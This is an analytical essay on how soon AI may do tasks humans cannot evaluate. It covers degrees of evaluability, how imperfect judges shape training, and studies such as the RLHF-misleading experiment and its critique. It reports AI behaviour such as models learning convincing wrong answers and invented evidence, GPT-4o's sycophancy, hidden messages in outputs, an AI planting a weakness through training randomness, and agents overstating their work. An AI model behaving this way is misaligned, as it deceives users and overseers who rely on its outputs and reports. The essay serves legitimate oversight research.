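# How soon AI must do tasks people cannot evaluate, and whether it transforms society first

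## The question and the terms it depends on

AI developers train their systems largely on judgements of the systems' own work. A person judges whether an answer is good, or a program that a person wrote tests it. Evaluation here means judging whether an AI system's output, or the way the system reached it, is good. As the systems improve, people give them harder tasks, and the results may eventually become too hard for people to judge. The question is how soon that might happen, and whether AI will transform society first.

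The question came out of alignment research, the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used "alignment" in this sense in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, and allowed that an aligned system might still make mistakes about how to help. Someone who can judge the results has a chance of catching both those mistakes and a system that isn't trying to help. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, observed in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, that much alignment work assumes, often without acknowledging it, that a human can understand what the AI is doing.

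### How training uses judgement

Training from human feedback is a loop. The model produces an output, such as a summary of an article, and a person rates it. The rating becomes the reward, the score the model is trained to increase. A training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make highly rated outputs more likely, and the loop repeats with a new output.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and the loop has to run many times, so developers often replace the rater with a second model. They collect human ratings, train the second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. Geoffrey Irving, also then at OpenAI, said in Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that this model reads some text and predicts a number, which makes its job a fairly standard language-processing task. The predictions add no knowledge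 beyond the ratings, so if the raters consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, an accurate predictor will score that answer highly too.

The word "consistently" matters because random and systematic errors affect training differently. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that a judge who erred at random 40% of the time would do no harm, since random errors average out over many ratings. He worried about systematic error, where people reach the wrong verdict on a whole class of questions. Training can then push the model towards the error as steadily as it would towards the truth.

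The other main source of reward is an automatically checked reward, which a program computes without a human rater. For example, a test suite runs a piece of code, or a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the last. Board games are the clearest case. Jan Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, pointed out that chess is easy to supervise because the trainer only has to look at who won. The system may play any legal moves, and nobody needs to understand its strategy.

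Human judgement is still present in these cases, but it comes earlier. In chess the rules settle what counts as winning. For software, somebody chose the tests, and code can pass all of them and fail on a case that the author never thought of. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to see whether the statement captures what they wanted to know. (Irving also remarked to the Future of Life Institute that existing theorem provers probably all contain small bugs.)

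The same difficulty grows when the reward is an outcome in the world. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that runs a company and whose trainers look only at profit, ignoring how it makes decisions. Anyone can read the profit off the accounts, but it takes a separate judgement to decide whether the AI earned it in ways people would accept. Christiano had serious safety concerns about leaving that judgement out. Both training methods therefore need someone, at some stage, who can tell good work from bad.

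### Doing a task and recognising it done well

Developers can also train a model on demonstrations, which means having it imitate examples of people doing the task. The model may combine the skills of many people and work faster than any of them, but the examples can only show things that somebody managed to do. Learning from evaluations depends instead on what people can recognise, and a rater can recognise good work without being able to produce it. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he is bad at gymnastics but can tell with some confidence when someone has done a graceful flip well.

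The advantage of evaluation over demonstration depends on how much easier it is to evaluate work than to do it. Leike thinks it is much easier in almost every domain. Professional sport makes sense only because spectators can tell who is playing well without being able to play that way themselves, and a buyer can choose between smartphones without knowing how to build one. He compares this with the belief in computer science that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Cryptography is one exception he gives, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He concedes that what matters is whether the rule holds for the work people will want from AI, and claims that it does for academic research, including alignment research.

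Recognition can also fail without the judge noticing. Irving described answers that look plausible, even excellent, but contain a hidden flaw. The judge approves such an answer but would change the verdict if shown the flaw. This is a bigger problem for training than a task that baffles the judge, because a baffled judge can at least decline to give a rating.

### The limit of human evaluation

Leike described the problem with a chart that plots the difficulty of tasks against progress in AI. One line rises because more capable AI can tackle harder tasks. The other marks the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate, which he said "doesn't scale with AI progress". It stays roughly level because a better model does not by itself make a rater read faster or know more physics. He pointed to a place on the chart where he expected training from human feedback to start failing.

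The limit of human evaluation is the point at which AI routinely has to do tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge with the time, expertise and ordinary tools available to them. Ordinary tools include a search engine or a calculator. They exclude scalable oversight, which refers to methods that use AI to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone, such as debate between two AI systems. Those methods aim to help people evaluate harder tasks, and excluding them keeps the definition from assuming how well they work.

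One simplification in this picture is the single rising line, because AI does not improve evenly. Christiano expected systems to understand some domains far better than any human while remaining worse than humans in many other respects. Each kind of work therefore has its own rising line, and the crossings will come at different times. The definition includes "routinely" so that a single engineering design nobody can follow does not count as society reaching the limit.

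Human judgement is also sometimes unsound on tasks within human ability, such as reading résumés. Irving told the Future of Life Institute about an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding name. The résumés with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks. Irving concluded that help with evaluation is worth having now, without waiting for very strong AI.

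People already do things whose results they cannot judge well. Leike gave the example of economic policy, and doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good. He guessed that society works on tasks at every level of difficulty, that evaluation gets worse as tasks get harder, and that this partly explains why institutions so often drift from their purpose. If he is right, society can survive doing tasks it cannot evaluate well, at least at the speed and scale of human institutions. It is less clear that this holds for AI systems, because training can push them much harder towards whatever the judges reward.

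The crossing is also hard to locate, because a rater who approves a flawed answer gets no signal that anything went wrong. To measure how often this happens, a researcher needs ground truth, a correct verdict to test the rater against, on a task that is both realistic and hard for people. Leike observed that these requirements conflict, because hard real-world tasks seldom come with a trusted answer. Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting known flaws in good answers and counting how many the raters find.

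### Unable to check and unwilling to check

The definition refers to tasks that AI *has to* do, which raises the question of why AI would have to do anything people cannot evaluate. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens or refuse it. If they refuse every such proposal, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

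People can always refuse to use a system they don't understand, so the pressure to use it comes from what they would lose by refusing. Christiano thought most of that loss came from competition. If people could opt out of competing and still keep what they owned, they could take as long as they liked to understand a system before using it. He expected perhaps a third of the problem to remain even without rivals, because most people want nicer things next year. On this view, the date of the limit depends partly on what companies and governments are willing to give up.

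Work that people choose not to check is different from work they cannot evaluate. Suppose a firm lets an AI answer its customers' letters and nobody reads the replies. Any competent employee could read one and judge whether it was right. The firm has chosen not to check, usually to save money, and it could reverse that choice next week by reading a sample. Unread replies can do real harm, but counting them would place the limit much too early. People can evaluate a task if competent people who looked at the result would reach the right verdict in the time they could realistically spend.

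Some cases fall between these. Leike imagined a language model writing an entire code base with subtle bugs that human reviewers would miss, as they already do in code that people write. A large team with a year to work might find nearly all of them. If nobody can supply the team or the year, people cannot evaluate the code in practice, even though a programmer could understand every line. Work can therefore become impossible to evaluate simply because there is more of it.

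### Transformative impact

Transformative impact means change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that transformative AI is AI that starts replacing humans in the great majority of economically useful tasks. He said that about two-thirds of national output currently goes to people as income. If machines made human labour obsolete, he said, that share would fall to roughly zero and the owners of capital would receive nearly everything.

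Large social effects are changes that fall short of this but are visible across a whole society, such as in employment, security or the pace of science. For example, Christiano supposed that AI with about the abilities of a crow could run much more flexible robots in manufacturing, logistics and construction. He guessed, with little confidence, that such work made up between 10% and 25% of the American economy. Automating all of it would put a great many people out of work and dominate politics for years, but most of the economy would still run on human work.

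Keeping the terms separate prevents their definitions from settling the question. If any large social effect counted as transformation, transformation would almost certainly come before AI had to do tasks people cannot evaluate, because weaker systems can produce large effects and people can more easily check their work. We would then learn little about the years when the most is at stake.

### Which comes first

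In his interview, Christiano raised early versions of both halves of the question. He said a weak AI can have the goal of doing something that looks good to its overseer. That goal no longer works for an AI much more capable than the overseer, and even defining the right behaviour becomes hard. He thought such problems would probably appear "long before AI is broadly-human level". He also said that transformative impacts should come significantly before broadly human-level AI, because a system far less well-rounded than a person might still beat people at science, as very small programs do at chess.

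So he placed both events before the same landmark but didn't say which would come first. His reasons were that an AI better than people at science would change the world quickly, and that people would struggle to follow its scientific reasoning. These reasons are closely related, which suggests the two events could happen close together. He also thought it plausible that only a few years, maybe two, would separate very significant economic impact from AI doing everything.

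In his March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving gave no date for when tasks would pass beyond human understanding. He did say that a certain point might be "fairly far off", but he meant the point when debates between AI systems would have to grow longer and longer to settle harder questions. He was more hopeful than Christiano about explanation. He did not expect "magic in decision making". If a very smart person has a better way to decide something, he thought, that person should be able to explain the reasoning somehow. Christiano agreed that hearing experts argue helps, but he noted that societies have a poor record of bridging really large gaps in expertise. How soon AI must do tasks people cannot evaluate depends heavily on which of them is right. If good answers nearly always come with reasons that an outsider can follow, that point is a long way off.

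There are three possible orders.

- **Impact first.** AI transforms society mainly through work that people can check. Safety work can then lean on human judgement through the years of greatest change, and its urgent task is to make sure that people do the checking they are capable of.
- **Limit first.** AI is doing work that people cannot judge while the economy still depends mostly on human labour. Ways of supervising such work then have to be ready before the transformation, because a fault in them would spread with every later use of the systems.
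- **Both together.** The same advances carry AI past human judgement and into most of the economy within a short time. Researchers would then have to develop and test new methods of supervision in the middle of the upheaval, with little chance to learn from one change before facing the other.

The order also affects how reassuring gradual progress is. Christiano argued that if AI improves step by step, people get a learning period in which they deploy many systems, watch some of them go wrong, and correct course before any single failure is fatal. This argument assumes that people can tell when a system has gone wrong, so it is strongest if impact comes first. If the limit comes first, people will mistake some of the failures in the learning period for successes.

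## Degrees of being beyond human evaluation

How often people mistake failures for successes depends on the kind of checking a task allows. "People cannot evaluate this" can mean at least five things, and each leaves a developer with a different signal to train on. From mildest to most severe, they are obvious success, costly checking, assisted checking, outcome only, and no usable check.

### Obvious success

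Sometimes people cannot do a task but recognise success at once, as with Irving and the gymnast's flip. Cook (2024) gives a purer example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second by multiplying the two numbers together.

This is the best possible training signal because raters or programs can judge every output quickly and with little effort, and their verdicts stay reliable even when the model becomes far better than any person.

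Evaluation usually goes wrong because success involves more than its most obvious part. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which anybody can quickly check is working. Clicking around the site will show that the photos load, but not whether it leaks passwords.

### Costly checking

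Experts can judge some work correctly, but doing so is slow and expensive. Leike, then at OpenAI, gave an example in his December 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, and that four reviewers then spend about three hours each on it. Reviewing takes far less time than writing, but 12 hours is a lot for one judgment in a training run. The same essay puts the human feedback behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, at about 50,000 comparisons. If each comparison took 12 hours of expert time, the full set would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 people working for a year.

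So the developer gets a small number of good verdicts, and can either train a second model to predict the rest or keep the experts for spot checks. The danger is that a cheaper test quietly replaces the expensive one. Leike's example is nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients on the label. Testing them takes costly laboratory equipment, so most buyers judge them by how they feel after taking them, and the market fills with poor products.

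### Assisted checking

In other cases the judge will miss the flaw however long they look, but will recognise it once something points it out. Leike said in his 2023 talk that if a second language model flags a possible bug in a large code base, he can decide whether it is a bug much more easily than he could find it himself.

The signal is a confirmed flaw, which shows that the code is bad. When the second model shows someone no bug, that person still doesn't know whether the code is good, because the model may have missed a bug or found one and not reported it.

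The judge may also be unable to tell whether a criticism is fair until somebody answers it. Irving described to the Future of Life Institute a test in which two people who knew quantum computing argued in front of a judge who didn't know the field. If one of them claims that a fast method exists, the other can demand to see it and then attack its details, until the disagreement comes down to some algebra that the judge can check by hand or with software. (Debate between AI systems, a form of scalable oversight, builds on this.)

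A formal tool such as a proof checker can do better, because it can pass work as well as fail it. The hard part then becomes stating what the work should achieve. In a reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a commenter imagines an app developer who receives a large chunk of code from a contractor. Tools can in principle prove that the code does what the developer wants, but the commenter argues that in practice, writing down what you want in the tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

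### Outcome only

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so strange that professional commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and as in chess, people could tell who had won without understanding the move.

Programs like this improve largely by playing against versions of themselves, with the result of each game as the reward. One result is very weak evidence about any particular move, since a player can blunder and still win, but playing many games fixes this. Suppose a change to the program raises its true chance of winning from 50% to 51%. The random error in a measured win rate is about 0.5/√n after n games. That is five percentage points after 100 games, which is too large to detect the improvement, but after 10,000 games it falls to half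 a point and the improvement begins to show.

Go allows this because every game starts from the same empty board and finishes quickly, and losing does no harm. Go also has a definition of winning, which most work lacks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts board games, which have a clear winner, with tasks such as running a business, which have no ready-made reward.

Now suppose an AI proposes a reform of a country's pension system. The country can adopt it only once, so n is 1. The effects take 30 years to arrive, and recessions and changes of government will also affect pensions in that time. Nobody can rerun those 30 years without the reform to see what difference it made. The training run will also have ended decades before the first real result arrives. A developer who wants a reward sooner has to use a substitute measure, such as a simulation or public opinion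 after a year, and the model will learn to do well on that measure.

Irreversible effects are worse still. If an AI designs an organism for release into the wild, a serious fault may not show up until the organism is released. In the particle-accelerator example that Christiano gave 80,000 Hours, one option is to approve a baffling design and see what happens. That is a reasonable way to learn only if people can survive a bad result and try again.

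Hindsight doesn't always help either. In another example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company will launch only once, and the whole product fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who built one small connector can't tell whether that part was to blame without a large and costly investigation, so the worker learns almost nothing from the failure.

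Even in Go, winning millions of games does not prove that a program can beat every opponent. Leike's essay mentions that people have found simple ways to exploit Go programs of superhuman strength. The programs had learned to beat the opponents they met in training, and an opponent who played differently could expose a weakness that had not shown up in those games.

### No usable check

In the last case, the judge has no basis for scoring the output. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a short entry on the LessWrong wiki, gives the example of a system meant to make pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them. The judge sees only the finished pictures and cannot tell which ones carry a message. The judge can therefore only give every picture the same score, so training does not favor clean pictures.

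In practice a developer will probably score something, such as how appealing the cats look. The scores then rise and the training seems to work, but nobody has measured the property that mattered. A one-off policy also belongs in this category if nobody can separate its effects from everything else that happened.

Any help has to come from outside the task. Developers can train the model on work that people can check and hope its good behaviour carries over, or they can look at how the model reached its answer. They can also decline to use the model for the task.

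A task can move between these cases when circumstances change. The most useful way to check ordinary software is to run it, but if people suspect that an AI has hidden something dangerous in the same program, they have to read the code carefully first. Leike asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it if you aren't allowed to run it, and he thinks that rewriting suspect code from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

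### The comparison with NP

Computer science has an exact version of "hard to find, easy to check", the class NP. Irving explained it to the Future of Life Institute as the problems where we can verify solutions once we have found them. Formally, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a checking program V such that, for any input x, the answer is yes exactly when some piece of evidence w makes V(x, w) accept. The length of w and the running time of V must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x.

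One example is the question of whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. The input x is the puzzle, w is a completed grid, and V checks that the grid matches the puzzle and breaks no rules. A second class, P, contains the problems that a program can answer quickly without being given w. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that P doesn't, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for a large class of problems, and Leike makes this the first item in his case.

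The comparison is useful, but it doesn't apply to most work that people want done. NP contains only problems that have a fast checker, so we can't learn from it how often real tasks have one. One commenter on Wentworth's essay gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves the buyer's long-term values. Nobody knows how to write V for that. Another commenter objected that this isn't a hard problem in the computer scientist's sense, because no one can describe a computation that would solve it even with unlimited time. I think the objection is correct, and it weakens the comparison for both sides.

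A problem in NP is also guaranteed to have easily checked evidence only when the answer is "yes". An attacker can show that a program has a security hole by demonstrating a working attack, but there is generally no equally short way to show that a program has no holes. In another example from jessicat's entry, a system solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, then hands over only part of its grid. The judge cannot easily tell whether that part belongs to a full solution, and solving the puzzle independently doesn't help much, since the judge will probably find a different solution. The system could prove that it does by handing over the rest of the grid, but it has no similar evidence to show that a picture contains no hidden message.

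For some properties, it is easy to make an example but impossible to check an arbitrary one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. One answer is for the judge to send back any program whose behaviour isn't clear and ask for a simpler version. This helps with confusing work, but not with work that looks clear and contains a trick.

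Finally, "fast" in this theory describes how the effort grows with the size of what is being checked, so a fast check can still take more hours than a person has. For example, a check that compares every line of a program with every other line counts as fast, but a million lines require about 500 billion comparisons, which is feasible for a computer but not for a human reviewer.

### When checking costs more than doing

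Christiano's plagiarism example shows how judging a book can take more work than writing it. An AI writes a book by copying from ten others. To be sure of catching it, a judge who doesn't know which ten has to compare the new book with every book the AI might have copied, say a million. At one book a day, the AI would need ten days to read its sources, and the judge would need more than 2,700 years to check them all.

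The judge loses because the AI knows which ten books it used and the judge doesn't, not because the AI is cleverer. jessicat makes the general point that a smarter overseer can still fail, because the weaker system may have had thoughts while choosing its output that the overseer never had. If the AI told the judge which books it used, the check would take about ten days of reading, as the copying did, which is tedious but feasible. A judge who could watch the AI consult the books could also check the work. If the AI absorbed the books during training, however, the judge would have no consultation to watch and would need to understand how the model stores what it has read.

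A search engine can easily find copied sentences, but ideas copied in new words are much harder to detect. This problem has already appeared in research written by language models. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) noted in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel and feasible such research was. They instead asked 13 experts to look for similarities with existing work, and reported that a considerable fraction of the documents were "smartly plagiarized". The experts' knowledge wasn't much use until they were told what to look for, and even then, failing to find a source couldn't prove that a document was original.

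### Is evaluation generally easier than generation?

Examples like these complicate the rule that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which many plans for supervising AI depend on. Leike's 2022 essay argues for the rule using sports and smartphones, which also appear in his later talk, and employment. A company cannot spend as many hours judging an employee as the employee spends working. If quick judgements carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped such judgements would do better than those that made them.

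Leike's most quantitative evidence is peer review at NeurIPS. In an experiment there, separate committees judged the same papers, and by his account they agreed on whether to accept 77% of the time. He calls this very high given how little time reviewing takes, and compares it with the roughly 70–80% agreement between people who rated outputs for OpenAI.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. The reviewers did better than that, so their judgements contain information, but they were well short of reliable. Agreement also doesn't show that the judgements were accurate, since two committees with the same blind spot will agree on the papers they both misjudge.

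The other examples also have a selection problem. People watch sports that spectators can follow, and companies tend to divide work into jobs that a manager can assess. Such cases show that evaluation is easy where people have made it easy. Leike says that his evidence doesn't prove the rule for alignment research, though he thinks it points strongly that way. He adds that if the rule failed there, human researchers would also be in trouble, because anyone who solved the problem would be unable to convince others. That may be true, but it is little reason to believe the rule holds.

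Wentworth claims that if he picked a random thing in his house, such as his keyboard or his refrigerator, and researched it deeply, he would usually find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He hadn't noticed the faults when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no reason to remove them. He expects alignment work that people hand over to AI to have hidden faults too. He thinks Christiano sees such faults as the exception, and that this difference explains most of their disagreement about AI. Wentworth gives almost no chance that Christiano is right on this point, but a significant chance that handing most alignment work to AI will succeed anyway.

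Wentworth's essay points to an earlier argument with Christiano about portable air conditioners, but otherwise doesn't include the deep research that would show how common the faults are. One participant in the discussion reported that when they learned more about popular products, they mostly found clever features they hadn't known about, rather than faults. They added that a buyer has little time for each purchase, and that finding a possible improvement after a long investigation doesn't make the purchase a mistake. Wentworth also couldn't have built a better refrigerator himself, so hidden faults in a refrigerator don't show that making one is easier than judging one.

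Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that judging a piece of work takes less effort than doing it. Leike's examples support this well, with exceptions that include plagiarism and, as he acknowledges, forged signatures. The second, which safe training depends on, is that the effort people actually put into judging is enough to catch the faults that matter. Wentworth's examples count against this claim, and Leike's don't rule out that it is false. Even if reviewing a paper took a tenth of the effort of writing it, reviewers who spent only a hundredth would still miss faults.

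It also depends on that claim holding when work is selected for how good it looks to a reviewer. A shopper or a conference reviewer mostly sees work by people who were trying to make something good. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post that made a similar case for automating alignment research, objected that choosing the strategies that look best to a reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. Another participant answered that nobody knows how serious this is for alignment research. Leike accepts the basic worry and describes an AI that plants a hidden weakness in a new model purely by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the trick would read the training code and approve it.

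How much imperfect review matters depends on the harm a missed error would do. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten is good enough for customer letters, where a missed error means an apology, but not for an organism that will be released into the wild. People who disagree about whether delegation works may be thinking of tasks with different stakes.

Neither side has shown that its rule holds for all work, and there may be no such rule. The answer can vary even within one field. For example, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. For a particular task, it is more useful to ask which check is available and how it tends to fail.

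| Degree | Example | Usable signal | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious success | A gymnast's flip; the prime factors of a huge number | Quick, cheap verdicts on every output | The visible success leaves out something that matters |
| Costly checking | A research paper; the contents of a supplement | A small number of expert verdicts | A cheaper and worse test replaces the experts |
| Assisted checking | A subtle bug in a large code base; a long formal proof | Confirmed flaws, or a tool's verdict on each step | Nobody points out the flaw, or the formal statement misses what people wanted |
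| Outcome only | A baffling move in Go; a pension reform | Results, averaged over many attempts where repetition is possible | Results come too late, only once, or with irreversible harm |
| No usable check | A picture that must contain no hidden message | None from the task itself | Training rewards appearance while the real property goes unmeasured |

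## What training does when its judges miss errors

When a judge approves a flawed answer, the model gets the same reward as it would for a correct one, and training on that reward makes similar answers more likely. Occasional oversights by the judge can therefore lead the model to make the same kind of error regularly.

### How approval selects for convincing errors

Suppose a model answers many questions, a person approves or rejects each answer, and the developer trains the model to imitate the approved ones. The person approves every correct answer and rejects every visibly wrong one, but also approves the wrong answers that are convincing.

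On an easy task, 50% of the answers are correct, 45% are visibly wrong and 5% are wrong but convincing. The person approves the correct and the convincing answers, 55% in total, so about 9% of the approved answers are wrong (5 out of 55). On a harder task, 10% are correct, 70% are visibly wrong and 20% are wrong but convincing. The person now approves 30%, and about 67% of the approved answers are wrong (20 out of 30).

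If c is the share of all answers that are correct and h the share that are convincing errors, the share of approved answers that are wrong is h/(c + h). Visible errors don't appear in the formula because the person removes them all. The harder task has a higher share of wrong answers among those approved because convincing errors are four times as common as in the easier task and correct answers are only a fifth as common.

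The numbers are invented, based on the assumption that harder tasks produce more convincing errors. Difficulty alone does not harm training if the errors remain obvious. If the harder task had produced 10% correct answers, 89% visible errors and 1% convincing ones, only 9% of the approved answers would be wrong.

Imitating the approved answers raises the model's accuracy on the harder task from 10% to 33%. But the person used to catch 70 of every 90 wrong answers and now catches none, so the approval rate is 100%. A developer looking only at that rate would conclude that the model had mastered the task.

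Further training can make this worse because it changes the model, while selection only picks among answers the model already gives. Training can therefore produce kinds of convincing error that the model rarely made before. When the model can't solve a problem, a polished wrong answer earns as much reward as a solution if judges miss the error, and it may be much easier to learn. The model can learn to give such answers without any intention to deceive.

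### Random and systematic errors

Judges can still train good models if their errors are random. Christiano's judge, who errs at random 40% of the time, approves 60% of correct answers and only 40% of wrong ones. If 101 such judges vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Training a model to predict many ratings has a similar effect, because the model learns the average verdict.

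More generally, if a judge errs with the same probability e on correct and wrong answers, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − e and a wrong one receives e. The difference, 1 − 2e, is positive whenever e is below one half. Each time this difference halves, the developer needs roughly four times as many ratings.

Systematic errors depend on the answer, so if all 101 judges share a blind spot, they all approve the same bad answer, and collecting more ratings only makes the developer more confident in it. The table shows results for three judges on the harder task, where 10% of answers are correct at the start. In each round, the model learns to reproduce the mix of answers that the judge approved in the previous round.

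| Correct answers after | Judge who errs at random 40% of the time | Judge who approves convincing errors | Judge who approves convincing errors and also rejects a fifth of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 14% | 33% | 29% |
| 5 rounds | 46% | 33% | 14% |
| 10 rounds | 86% | 33% | 5% |
| 20 rounds | over 99% | 33% | under 1% |

The random judge looks worst after one round but does best in the end. At the start it is wrong about 40% of answers, while the judge in the middle column is wrong about only 20%. A judge's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge can train a model. The last column is the most worrying, and it could describe a judge who distrusts correct answers that are unfamiliar or hard to follow.

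Real judges make both random and systematic errors, so the reply holds only to the extent that their errors are random. Errors are probably less random on the tasks that matter most here. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and it counts parts of AI safety research among them.

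### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training from human feedback makes errors harder for people to catch. They chose tasks with known answers so they could check every human verdict. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote a program to solve a problem.

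The researchers designed the rewards to imitate human approval. For reading, they tried one reward model that predicted people's verdicts on this kind of task and another that predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they watched how people checked programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

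People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

Training raised the approval rate by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but it barely increased how often the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in reading with the task-specific reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% in reading with the general reward, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

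The judges put in no less effort after training, spending an average of 558 seconds on each program compared with 540 before. But the trained reading model contradicted itself less and invented more plausible evidence, and the wrong programs became harder to read. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, though programs like it usually failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

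Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and challenged the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. The code also shortened the passages given to the model in training so much that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward could only favour arguments that sounded good. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either, but Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help.

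Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full text and using a newer base model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. This supports the reply about imperfect judges, since a reward learned from ordinary people's preferences trained a model to answer much more accurately. But they repaired only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the remaining wrong answers. The missing text also doesn't fully explain the original result. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

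The original experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth. Unlike the reward models, the human judges could see the passage, yet arguments that had been rewarded without it still fooled them. The judges had three minutes, which is too little time to properly read a text of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

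### Persuasion and judgement

Training made Wen's models convincing by accident. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, measured how persuasive AI systems are when asked to be. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The four experiments, including one on charitable giving, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

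The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI systems moved it by 12.9. In the giving experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional canvassers did. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

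The source of the advantage matters more for evaluation than its size. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters coached on how to beat it. Persuasion correlated more closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate ones. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

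A rater who judges answers by how informative they feel could reward a long list of claims whether or not the claims are true. This error is systematic, and many raters might share it.

The study doesn't show that AI can fool a careful evaluator. Nobody asked the participants to look for mistakes or paid them to find any, and they heard only one side, for about 14 minutes. They were also giving opinions on policy, which has no answer key. Someone judging a program can run it, and someone reviewing a paper can look up its references. The result is most relevant to tasks where the judge has no such check and must rely on the AI's own account.

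### The GPT-4o update

Ordinary users' approval has already pushed ChatGPT in the wrong direction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

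OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If millions of users share that preference, combining their ratings won't remove it.

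The error then got through the checks before launch. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. It had relied on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so both missed the same problem. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and later said that launching it had been the wrong call.

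People are well able to recognise flattery, and here they did so within a few days. The quick ratings failed because the people giving them were the ones being flattered. OpenAI's explanation doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so their contribution remains uncertain.

### Agents that overstate their work

By 2026 developers were using models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and then report what they did. Reading the report takes much less time than inspecting the work, and an optimistic report can win approval for incomplete work.

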